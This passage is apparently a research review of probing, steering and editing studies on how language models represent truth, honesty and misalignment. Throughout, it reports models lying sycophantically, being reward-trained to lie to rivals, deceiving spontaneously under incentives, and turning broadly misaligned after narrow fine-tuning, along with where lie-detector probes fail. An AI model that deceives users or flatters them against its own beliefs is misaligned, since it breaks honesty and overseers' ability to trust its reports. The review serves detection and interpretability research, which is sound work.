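Much of the evidence about how models represent honesty comes from probes rather than steering. If a probe trained on statements about cities accurately classifies new statements about cities, the activations contain a signal that correlates with truth in that domain. If the probe also works on statements about chemistry, which researchers call transfer, the same signal correlates with truth there too. Neither result shows what the signal represents, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from such results about whether models have one representation of truth or many.

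### Control tasks

A flexible probe may learn a task with little help from the model's representation of the property. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags, which a probe can only memorise. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task (a different quantity from the selectivity of steering).

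A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the second could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorising words. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method was the least selective according to control tasks but the most selective according to its other tests. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about randomly assigned tags.

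A truth probe may learn something that merely correlates with truth in its training data, and transfer tests can expose this. Memorisation is less of a worry, because most truth probes are linear and researchers test them on statements that weren't in the training data.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested transfer in Llama 3.3 70B with true and false statements of five types: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes), logical (99 < 100), fictional (Peter Pan can fly) and ethical (whether an action is wrong). They added two datasets of lies.

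To test sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions to find its own answers, then asked again as a user with an impressive biography who proposed an answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model dropped its own answer for the user's, which happened 8.5 per cent of the time. In the matching honest case, the user proposed the answer the model already favoured. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting agreement.

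In expectation-inverted lying, the user tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues label true statements as the lies.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, well below chance. A probe that partly tracked literal truth would be expected to score this way, because its training labels were reversed. However, a single linear probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them.

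The gap between sycophantic lying and other falsehoods comes partly from the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70B model, but 0.62 in the chat version. The Qwen models showed a similar change only with more strongly regularised probes, so the size of the gap also depends on how one trains the probe.

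### Weighting the cosine by covariance

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, concluded that models have many irreconcilable representations of truth. They trained probes to predict whether Qwen 2.5 7B's answers were correct on seven datasets. Probes transferred among three general-knowledge datasets, but biology and mathematics remained isolated. Most pairs of probes had cosine similarities below 0.5, and cosine similarity correlated with how well a probe transferred (0.59).

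Ying and colleagues reply that the ordinary cosine is the wrong measure. It treats all 8,192 dimensions of an activation equally, although their activations varied along fewer than 100 of them to any real extent. A probe's weights in the other dimensions hardly affect its scores, but they can make two similar probes look unrelated. The covariance-weighted (or Mahalanobis) cosine corrects for this:

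cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B)),

where w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along the first of two dimensions and 1 along the second, and are uncorrelated. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, which makes them look nearly opposite. Their weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83.

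Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. This close fit largely follows from the formula, which is identical to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe ranks a domain almost perfectly, another probe whose scores correlate with it will also rank that domain well. The result is good evidence that two truth directions can be related even when their ordinary cosine is low, but it doesn't explain why some probes agree and others don't.

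### Two fallacies about transfer

Ying and colleagues object to two inferences common in this debate. One, mentioned earlier, is that if a probe fails to transfer, no general direction exists. Suppose truth shifts activations slightly along a shared direction in every domain, and truth about cities also shifts them a lot along a second direction. A probe trained on cities will mostly use the second direction. In another domain, activations may vary along that direction for reasons unrelated to truth, enough to outweigh the shared signal. The probe then fails even though the shared direction exists.

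The other fallacy is to infer from a probe's good transfer that the model has no domain-specific directions. A probe that works in five domains may use what they share, and each domain may also have its own direction that the probe doesn't need.

To show that both kinds of direction exist, Ying and colleagues developed Stratified INLP (iterative nullspace projection). They first alternated between training a probe and removing its direction, as Elazar and colleagues did, using data from all domains. This produced the five general directions mentioned earlier. The first was 85 per cent accurate on logical statements and 100 per cent accurate on a test in which the model lies about insider trading. The researchers then removed directions shared by only some of the domains, and finally trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of the resulting directions were accurate in their own domain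 and close to chance in the others.

In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues erased everything that a linear probe could use to recognise one type of truth, then retrained the probes for the other types. The retrained probes were still perfect on their own type, but each now transferred to some domains and failed on others. They conclude that truth directions range from general to specific, with many shared by a few domains.

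They then steered Llama 3.1 8B along the directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer), where the wrong answer was of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the logarithms are natural, the domain-specific directions raised the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5 per cent and the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. The effects were largest where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and minimal where it favoured the wrong one.

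Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the test suited the specific directions, many of which came from factual datasets. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The comparison therefore shows only that most of these specific directions steered better on factual questions, not that specific directions steer better in general.

### One concept or a sum of several

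A probe trained on several domains together can succeed in all of them without finding anything they share. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Suppose the activation is t·a for statements about cities and t·b for statements about chemistry, where a and b are perpendicular and have length 1. The probe w = a + b gives a score of t in both domains, although the model has two unrelated truth directions. With thousands of dimensions, a probe could add up many such directions.

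Ying and colleagues suggest something similar. If the general direction is a superposition of specific directions, and only the specific ones affect the output, that would explain why the general direction is good for monitoring but bad for steering.

The labels are also evidence against a single concept of truth. The joint probe has to rate a true statement as honest in an ordinary context and as a lie when the user has asked for dishonesty, so its direction can't simply represent literal truth. It also can't simply represent what the user expects, because in the sycophancy data the model gives the user's answer whether or not it is lying. A direction that handles both cases probably combines at least two things.

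Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their datasets performed about as well as one made by adding the weights of seven separate probes. They argue that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another, so the directions must be roughly orthogonal. But if all seven probes had been identical, adding them would have made the weights seven times larger and left the AUROC unchanged. The result is therefore compatible with either a single concept or a sum of separate ones.

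Leaving a domain out of training is a better test. A probe for a general concept should still work in the omitted domain, while one that sums domain-specific directions should fail there. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh, performance fell substantially in every domain. No combination of the other six probes' directions could match a probe trained on the seventh dataset. However, Ying and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly to new tasks.

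*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) illustrates how results from a single dataset can mislead. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.18 to 0.47 on the HaluEval dataset, while a probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions had an absolute cosine similarity of only 0.08. Training on several datasets improved transfer, but by at most 5.2 percentage points in GPT-2 models.

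Even if the directions are separate, the same parts of the network may produce them. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked attention heads in 12 models by how differently they responded to users' true and false claims, and separately to true and false statements. The two rankings shared a median of 67 per cent of their top heads. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28 to 81 per cent but hardly changed the model's accuracy at judging statements. For matters of opinion, overlapping sets of heads wrote along a nearly orthogonal direction, so shared heads don't imply shared directions.

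Pandey also reports much better transfer than Ying and colleagues, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 from sycophancy to false statements in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. He attributes their weaker results to probes that overfit the full activation, but according to his appendix, his own probes were also trained on full activations. I think a difference in labels is a more likely explanation. His sycophancy probe is trained to detect whether the *user's* claim is false, before the model has replied, so it is natural for it to transfer to other false statements. Ying and colleagues' probe has to detect whether the model's *reply* departs from the model's own belief.

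### Truth and the expected answer

In most training data for truth probes, the true answer is also the one the model is supposed to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) separates the two with a game. The system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these trials gets identical labels whether it is meant to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials, the two are always opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

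Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 for truth on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, which a developer may not have. It may also have picked up a leftover copy of the true bit from the prompt. When models had to work out the bit from a comparison instead, similar probes still reached 1.000 in the later layers of two models, though these models lied to rivals only part of the time.

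The ambiguity also affects *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), in which Long, Fu and colleagues told models to judge statements either correctly or incorrectly. Linear probes could predict the instructed answer in both conditions, and the researchers infer that the factual signal survives an instruction to deceive. But under that instruction the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other. The probe's accuracy therefore can't show which of the two the activations represent.

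### Role-play

A model playing a flat-earther gives false answers that its character believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected such answers for 15 characters and counted them as lies because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They first tested whether probes could distinguish honest answers under the assistant's prompt from false answers under the character's prompt. A probe could pass this test just by recognising the prompt, so they also tested probes with both answers under the character's prompt.

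In a further test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. For example, the user asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two replies were "(13)" and "[11]". The probes included one from *Did you lie?* (2026), which asks the model afterwards whether it lied and reads the activation at its yes or no. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Formatting test |
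|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

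The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data include questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer, which separates truth from compliance. They conclude that earlier probes partly tracked compliance and how likely the model was to give an answer.

Compliance can't be the whole explanation, though. The probe trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt scored worst on the formatting test but best among the earlier probes when both answers shared a character's prompt. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the formatting test and on similar tests for likelihood and the character's beliefs, but scored 0.171 when both answers shared a character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues accept that other confounders probably remain.

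*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) likewise warns that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. It found that the direction separating falsehoods that people in some historical era believed from those they didn't was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answer and then froze it. The probe followed whichever answer the model kept after the user replied. Such a probe may track the model's current commitment to an answer rather than the answer's truth.

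### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Researchers train many honesty probes on models they have told to lie, but developers mostly want to catch lies that nobody asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B, using scenarios that either instructed the model to deceive or gave it an incentive to. The cosine similarity between the instructed and spontaneous deception directions was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission.

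Probes trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, while those trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception. When the probes also had to name the type of deception, those trained on instructed examples recognised only 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 per cent of spontaneous omissions. One reason may be that a judge model labelled the spontaneous replies by their content, while the labels for instructed deception came from the instruction, so a probe could succeed on the instructed examples by detecting the instruction.

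Steering showed a different asymmetry. In scenarios with an incentive, adding the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100, while the spontaneous direction raised it to 45.9. For omission, the spontaneous direction had the larger effect, 87.8 against 75.5. The settings clearly have something in common, but which one provides the better direction depends on the tool and the type of deception.

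### Dependence on the prompt

Small changes in wording can also produce a different probe. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and trained a new ally-only probe for each wording. The AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Most of this range seems to come from retraining the probe rather than from changes in how the model represents the truth, because a single probe trained on one wording and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all the others. For the wording where the new probe scored 0.080, the frozen one scored 0.986, although both had been perfect on ally trials.

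*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measures how much the direction itself changes with the prompt's framing. Noël studied evaluation awareness, or whether a model represents that someone is testing it. He wrote six framings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, then computed a difference-in-means vector for each of the 36 pairs, using the same tasks throughout. Vectors from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, while vectors from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Noël didn't test honesty, but researchers build many truth directions in the same way.

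*Did you lie?* found that its scores were much less sensitive to the question's wording. Asking whether the model had been honest, or whether its answer was truthful, changed the probe's median balanced accuracy from 0.82 to 0.79. But these questions are close paraphrases, and probes can have similar accuracy without having similar directions. If two honesty directions come from different prompts, a cosine of 0.4 between them may reflect the prompts rather than two kinds of honesty. Building both directions from several shared sets of prompts would help show which explanation is right.

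## When reading, steering and editing disagree

A direction can be good for reading a trait and bad for controlling it, like the general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found. A success rate may indicate any of four properties:

- Decodable: a probe can read the trait from the activations, and does so better than a suitable control.
- Steerable: changing the activations along a direction is sufficient to change the behaviour.
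- Relied on: removing the direction changes the behaviour, so the model needs it in normal operation.
- Editable: a lasting change to the weights changes the behaviour, including in situations that the edit did not target.

In the earlier example where either of two components is enough to produce agreement with a false sum, each component is steerable but the model doesn't rely on it. If the model agrees only when both are active, removing one prevents agreement, but activating one alone doesn't produce it. A third component that only records the outcome would be perfectly decodable, but activating it wouldn't produce agreement and removing it wouldn't prevent it. An edit to the last layer could make the model answer 6 without changing any of the three components.

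### Readable but hard to control

People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, which they might still win back, than after a settled loss. Economists call this the realisation effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) computed a difference-in-means vector at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts about open and settled outcomes. The vector also separated the two kinds of outcome in new prompts, including some that a different model wrote.

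They then steered along this vector while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. If the vector controlled risk-taking, steering towards "settled" and towards "open" should have had opposite effects. Instead, at equal strengths, the average wager rose by 7 francs in one direction and 12 in the other, and the median change was zero at every strength. Within matched pairs of prompts, the difference along the vector was also nearly uncorrelated with the difference in wagers (r = 0.072).

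This is a clear gap between reading and control, but there may have been no behaviour for steering to control. Without steering, the models that Walsh and Barkett tested wagered more when a loss was framed as settled, the opposite of the human pattern. Gemma may hardly use the information about whether an outcome is open or settled. When asked directly which it was, Gemma was right only 52 per cent of the time, although some of those prompts repeated the instruction by mistake.

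*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) describes an attempt to correct a model's medical answers by steering. Llama 3.1 8B gets some exam questions right in most of ten attempts but reasons its way to a wrong answer in the others, which Liu calls overthinking. A probe distinguished these wrong attempts from other wrong attempts with 71.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.7 per cent for always giving the more common label. None of 29 ways of steering reliably improved accuracy on a 1,273-question test. Across questions, the probe's confidence was uncorrelated with the effect of steering (r = −0.002).

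The overthinking direction did affect the model, though. When Liu reran some of the conditions and recorded the full replies, steering changed 38 to 56 per cent of the answers, more often for the worse than for the better. Removing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. The model therefore seems to rely on the direction, even though steering along it doesn't correct mistakes.

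Liu suggests that steering against overthinking may also disturb reasoning the model needs, because about 88 per cent of the overthinking vector lies along a general direction between correct and incorrect answers. The refusal direction has almost no such overlap, and the same code steered refusal successfully. However, this comparison has only two cases, and they also differ in what steering has to achieve. A model can refuse any request, but moving its activations towards those of an average correct answer doesn't supply a missing medical inference. A small nonlinear network trained to adjust the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so part of the failure may come from using fixed vectors.

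### Which parts of a probe the model uses

A model may also use some parts of a direction and ignore others. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B to give wrong answers about whether statements were true. They split a truth probe into features from a sparse autoencoder and ranked the features twice, once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

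Removing features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model's answers changed up to 27 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1 per cent for random features. The probe-only features had a much larger effect on the probe's score. Removing the 16 features to which the answers were most sensitive changed only 5.4 per cent of the answers, which suggests that the shared features' larger effect did not come merely from taking the answers into account when selecting them.

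The 27 per cent comes from removing 54 features, and the difference was smaller in a stricter test. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, removing the shared features changed 12.2 per cent of answers and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5 per cent. Removing the whole truth direction changed 18.1 per cent, so the model relies on it to some extent.

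It is less clear that this direction represents truth. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and lowered accuracy from 40 to 33 per cent. The model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so many more answers could change from "True" to "False" than the reverse. Even so, removing features that simply favour the word "True" could produce the same result.

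### When the best probe is a poor steering vector

If steering along a probe's direction fails, another direction may still work. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between the user's instructions and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. For example, one might ask for plain prose and the other for JSON, a data format. Llama 3.1 8B usually follows the user. A probe on the activation just before the reply predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 per cent for a classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of wording.

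Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance with the system prompt only from 13.2 to 15.6 per cent. Steering along the average of four other probes, each trained on one type of conflict, raised it to 53.0 per cent.

A probe can be accurate for reasons that make it bad for steering. The best-separating direction came from a formula that, for uncorrelated dimensions, divides the difference between the two groups in each dimension by the variance in that dimension:

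weight = difference in means / variance.

Suppose the groups differ by 2 along a noisy dimension with a variance of 4, and by 0.1 along a quiet one with a variance of 0.001. The probe's weights are then 0.5 and 100, so it points almost entirely along the quiet dimension, even though nearly all of the difference between the groups lies along the noisy one. Adding the probe's vector would mostly change a coordinate that normally varies little and that later layers may hardly use.

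The averaged probe's success doesn't establish that one variable settles every conflict, because the earlier toy model of a fragmented trait predicts this success too. Across all four types of conflict, the averaged probe reached 39.5 per cent at a strength where the separate probes reached only 11 to 26 per cent. If each separate probe mainly affected its own type, each would score poorly overall, and their average could do better by affecting all four.

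### Control without a readable answer

Steering can also work when researchers can't read the answer from the activations. A function vector makes a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. To compute one, researchers typically subtract the average activation on prompts without worked examples from the average on prompts with them. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested function vectors for 12 tasks in six models. For each task, Nadaf also used the model's final conversion step to turn the activations at every layer of an unsteered run into logits, to see whether the correct answer was already there.

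In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, Nadaf found that steering could elicit answers that weren't readable. The reverse, which Nadaf had expected to find, happened in only 3. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering produced the correct capital 88 per cent of the time, but the conversion ranked it among the top ten words in at most 5.6 per cent of cases.

Whether an answer counts as readable depends on the decoder. A small nonlinear probe could read the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, judged against a control probe trained on shuffled answers. Without the control, the nonlinear probe would have seemed to read the colours of objects, because it scored 82 to 88 per cent, but it could get those scores by always guessing common colours.

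At the last layer, the final conversion gives the model's own prediction, so a low score there means that the unsteered model wasn't about to name the capital. The function vector probably sets the task and the remaining layers work out the answer, which would explain how steering can succeed despite a low score. Traits such as sycophancy may be more like tasks than particular words. If so, a low score on Billa's accessibility measure would be weak evidence that steering them will fail.

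### Function vectors and concept vectors

The parts of a model that drive a task may differ from those that represent it most consistently. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested this with seven relations, such as opposites and cause and effect. It presented each relation as open-ended questions in English and in another language, and as multiple-choice questions.

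They scored every attention head in two ways. For causal effect, they copied the head's average output from prompts with proper examples into a run with scrambled examples, and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. For consistency, they compared the head's outputs for every pair of prompts and checked whether the outputs were more similar when the prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. The top-20 lists for the two scores had no heads in common in Llama 3.1 70B, and at most four in the other three models.

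A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads with the largest causal effects. Opiełka and colleagues use the term "concept vector" for the sum over the most consistent heads instead. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly at right angles to each other.

In one test, the prompt mixed examples of opposites with translations into French, and ended with the word "salty". A function vector for opposites taken from English open-ended questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 points. One taken from French questions mostly promoted the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and one taken from multiple-choice questions mostly promoted an opening bracket. The concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from. But they generally had smaller effects than function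 vectors used in their original format, and almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation.

A model can therefore have a fairly general representation of a concept and still depend mainly on parts that are specific to a format. How specific those parts are depends on which formats one compares. Nadaf found that function vectors transferred well between wordings of the same task. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, accuracy on opposites was 73.8 per cent with the original wording and 74.4 per cent with others. Because the choice of formats matters, there is reason to test a trait vector derived from multiple-choice questions in ordinary conversation before calling it general.

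Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the consistent heads may detect a relation that the causal heads then apply, or that they may be a backup. The method that Gong and colleagues used on GPT-2 could help distinguish these possibilities. If the consistent heads are a backup, removing them should have a much larger effect once the causal heads are also removed.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

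Editing can succeed in a part of the network that doesn't store the thing being changed. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, showed this for facts. They located each fact by causal tracing, which damages a prompt and then restores some of the activations:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save the activations. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
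2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but put back the saved activations at one position in a few neighbouring layers.

The tracing effect is the increase in the probability of "Seattle" between steps 2 and 3. If it is large, the restored activations carry the fact.

The editing method ROME writes a new fact into a single MLP layer. If it works by replacing the stored fact, it should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 6, where researchers usually apply ROME to this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers, the correlation was near zero.

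The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this by only 0.1 points. ROME scored above 96 per cent on average in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little in other experiments, including ones that erased facts or used different editing methods. In those, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points.

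Because the residual stream is a sum, an edit could override a fact without changing the layers that store it. Suppose layers 15 to 17 raise the logit for "Seattle" by 4 relative to "Boston", and an edit at layer 6 lowers it by 9. The total is −5, so the model answers "Boston" even though layers 15 to 17 still contribute their 4. Hase and colleagues propose a similar hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

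An edit to a trait could work in the same way. Training against sycophancy might add a tendency that counteracts the original one without removing it. A low rate of sycophancy after training therefore wouldn't show that the edit had acted on the model's representation of sycophancy or removed it.

### One narrow lesson, many behaviours

To judge whether a model represents a trait as a single variable, how far an edit spreads is better evidence than whether it succeeds. If training on one narrow behaviour changes many others, they may share a variable that the training altered. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona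 Subspace*).

After training on insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers kept the same code but framed it in the training prompts as material for a security course. This suggests that the model generalised something about the apparent intent behind the code.

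Spread alone doesn't establish a shared variable, because fine-tuning changes many weights and could alter many separate dispositions at once. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components in three copies of Qwen 2.5 3B, one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous extreme-sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how far each one moved the activations towards a misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies.

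Next, they replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers:

| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Replacing the three shared heads' outputs in one copy with those from another preserved 59 to 119 per cent of the heads' effect on the first copy's preference for misaligned answers. This is good evidence that the copies partly share a mechanism, but these tests used only nine prompts, and the medical copy was still misaligned more than half as often as before.

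Nadaf tested whether the shared variable exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf ran Qwen 2.5 14B on the same replies twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. For each of four subjects, including medicine and code, the main differences between the two sets of activations defined a four-dimensional subspace. These subspaces overlapped by 51 per cent on average, compared with 0.08 per cent for random ones.

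Adding these persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. By these tests, the directions are sufficient for misalignment and necessary for it to develop.

But removing the directions also eliminated the narrow bad advice that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The model may have been unable to learn to give bad advice, which would have left no bad behaviour to generalise. And when Nadaf removed the directions only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by just 36 per cent. Other mechanisms may produce misalignment in the trained model, or removal may be less effective at that stage.

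A model may also represent a trait with several variables. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that fine-tuning on misaligned data amplified several features, including ones related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models and brought misaligned models close to their original rates. As with refusal, several directions may have much the same effect.

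### A steerable trait that resists editing

Nadaf also tried three ways of editing misalignment out of the weights after fine-tuning, and all failed. One subtracted the persona component from the weight changes made by fine-tuning. This component was only 0.3 per cent of the total change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment.

Another edit changed the matrices that write into the residual stream so that they would no longer write along the persona directions. Injecting these directions still brought misalignment back, and the injection didn't need to be any stronger than before the edit. This is partly to be expected, because changing what some layers write doesn't change how later layers respond. More surprisingly, when Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97 per cent of them lay inside the subspace that the edit should have cleared.

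Persona directions can therefore be used for steering, and the trained model relies on them at least in part, but they have not yet led to a way to edit the trait. Hase and colleagues found the reverse for facts, where edits worked in layers that seemed not to store the fact. In both cases, an experiment on activations was a poor guide to which weights to change. Misalignment may still be editable, because the failed edits targeted weight directions that overlapped with the misalignment direction only about as much as expected by chance. Nadaf has not yet tried editing the directions in which fine-tuning concentrated its changes.

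### Ordinary generalisation as a rival explanation

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They measured the distance between the original model's activation on each of 822 test prompts and its average activation on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful replies. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with only −0.07 in the original models. The correlation would probably be weaker for individual prompts, since the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer.

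A shared variable could produce the same pattern if fine-tuning raised it most on prompts similar to the training data. According to Li and colleagues, earlier work by Soligo and colleagues found cosines mostly above 0.8 between the misalignment directions of models fine-tuned on different datasets. In Olmo 3.1 32B, Li and colleagues found a similar cosine of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code, which is a stronger objection to a shared variable.

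Ablating the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, but ablating the insecure-code model's direction in the medical model raised misalignment to 15.28 per cent. The low cosine between the two directions alone would not rule out a shared mechanism, since refusal vectors with low cosines can act through much the same circuit. The increase is harder to explain if both directions represent one misalignment variable.

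They also argue against the idea that the model adopts a general evil persona. When they told models to be evil, distance from the training data had an average correlation of −0.08 with how harmful the replies were, compared with −0.75 for models fine-tuned on insecure code. But the four models differed widely. In Gemma the correlation under the evil prompt was +0.69, while in Olmo it was −0.66, about the same as after fine-tuning.

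The evidence for a shared variable is therefore much stronger among models trained on bad advice than between those models and models trained on insecure code. Haseeb and Tahir used only advice data, so their finding of shared heads doesn't answer the objection. Nadaf found that code shared the persona subspace, but extracted that subspace with prompts. When Nadaf fine-tuned on insecure code, only 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for the harmless educational version, so this did not reproduce Betley's original contrast. A more direct test would start with a model that normally becomes misaligned when fine-tuned on either bad advice or insecure code, and remove the same persona directions during each fine-tuning. If this prevented misalignment in both cases while the model still learned the narrow task, it would be strong evidence that the two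 share a variable.

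## What causal abstraction demands of a claim about representation

If one variable drives two behaviours, changing it should change both. But two separate variables can often produce the same result, so a claim that a single variable drives both needs a more demanding test. In the test that the theory of causal abstraction provides, a researcher writes down a small causal model of how the network might produce the behaviours, then checks whether interventions on the network have the effects that the small model predicts.

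### Two models of sycophancy

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and rules that compute each variable's value from the values of other variables. An intervention replaces one of these rules with a fixed value.

Suppose every user mentions a false sum. Some users insist on it, some fish for praise, some do both and some do neither. Here are two causal models of the replies:

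- H1 has one sycophancy variable, S. When S is 1, the model agrees with the sum and praises the user. When S is 0, it does neither.
- H2 has two variables, A and P. The model agrees when A is 1 and praises when P is 1.

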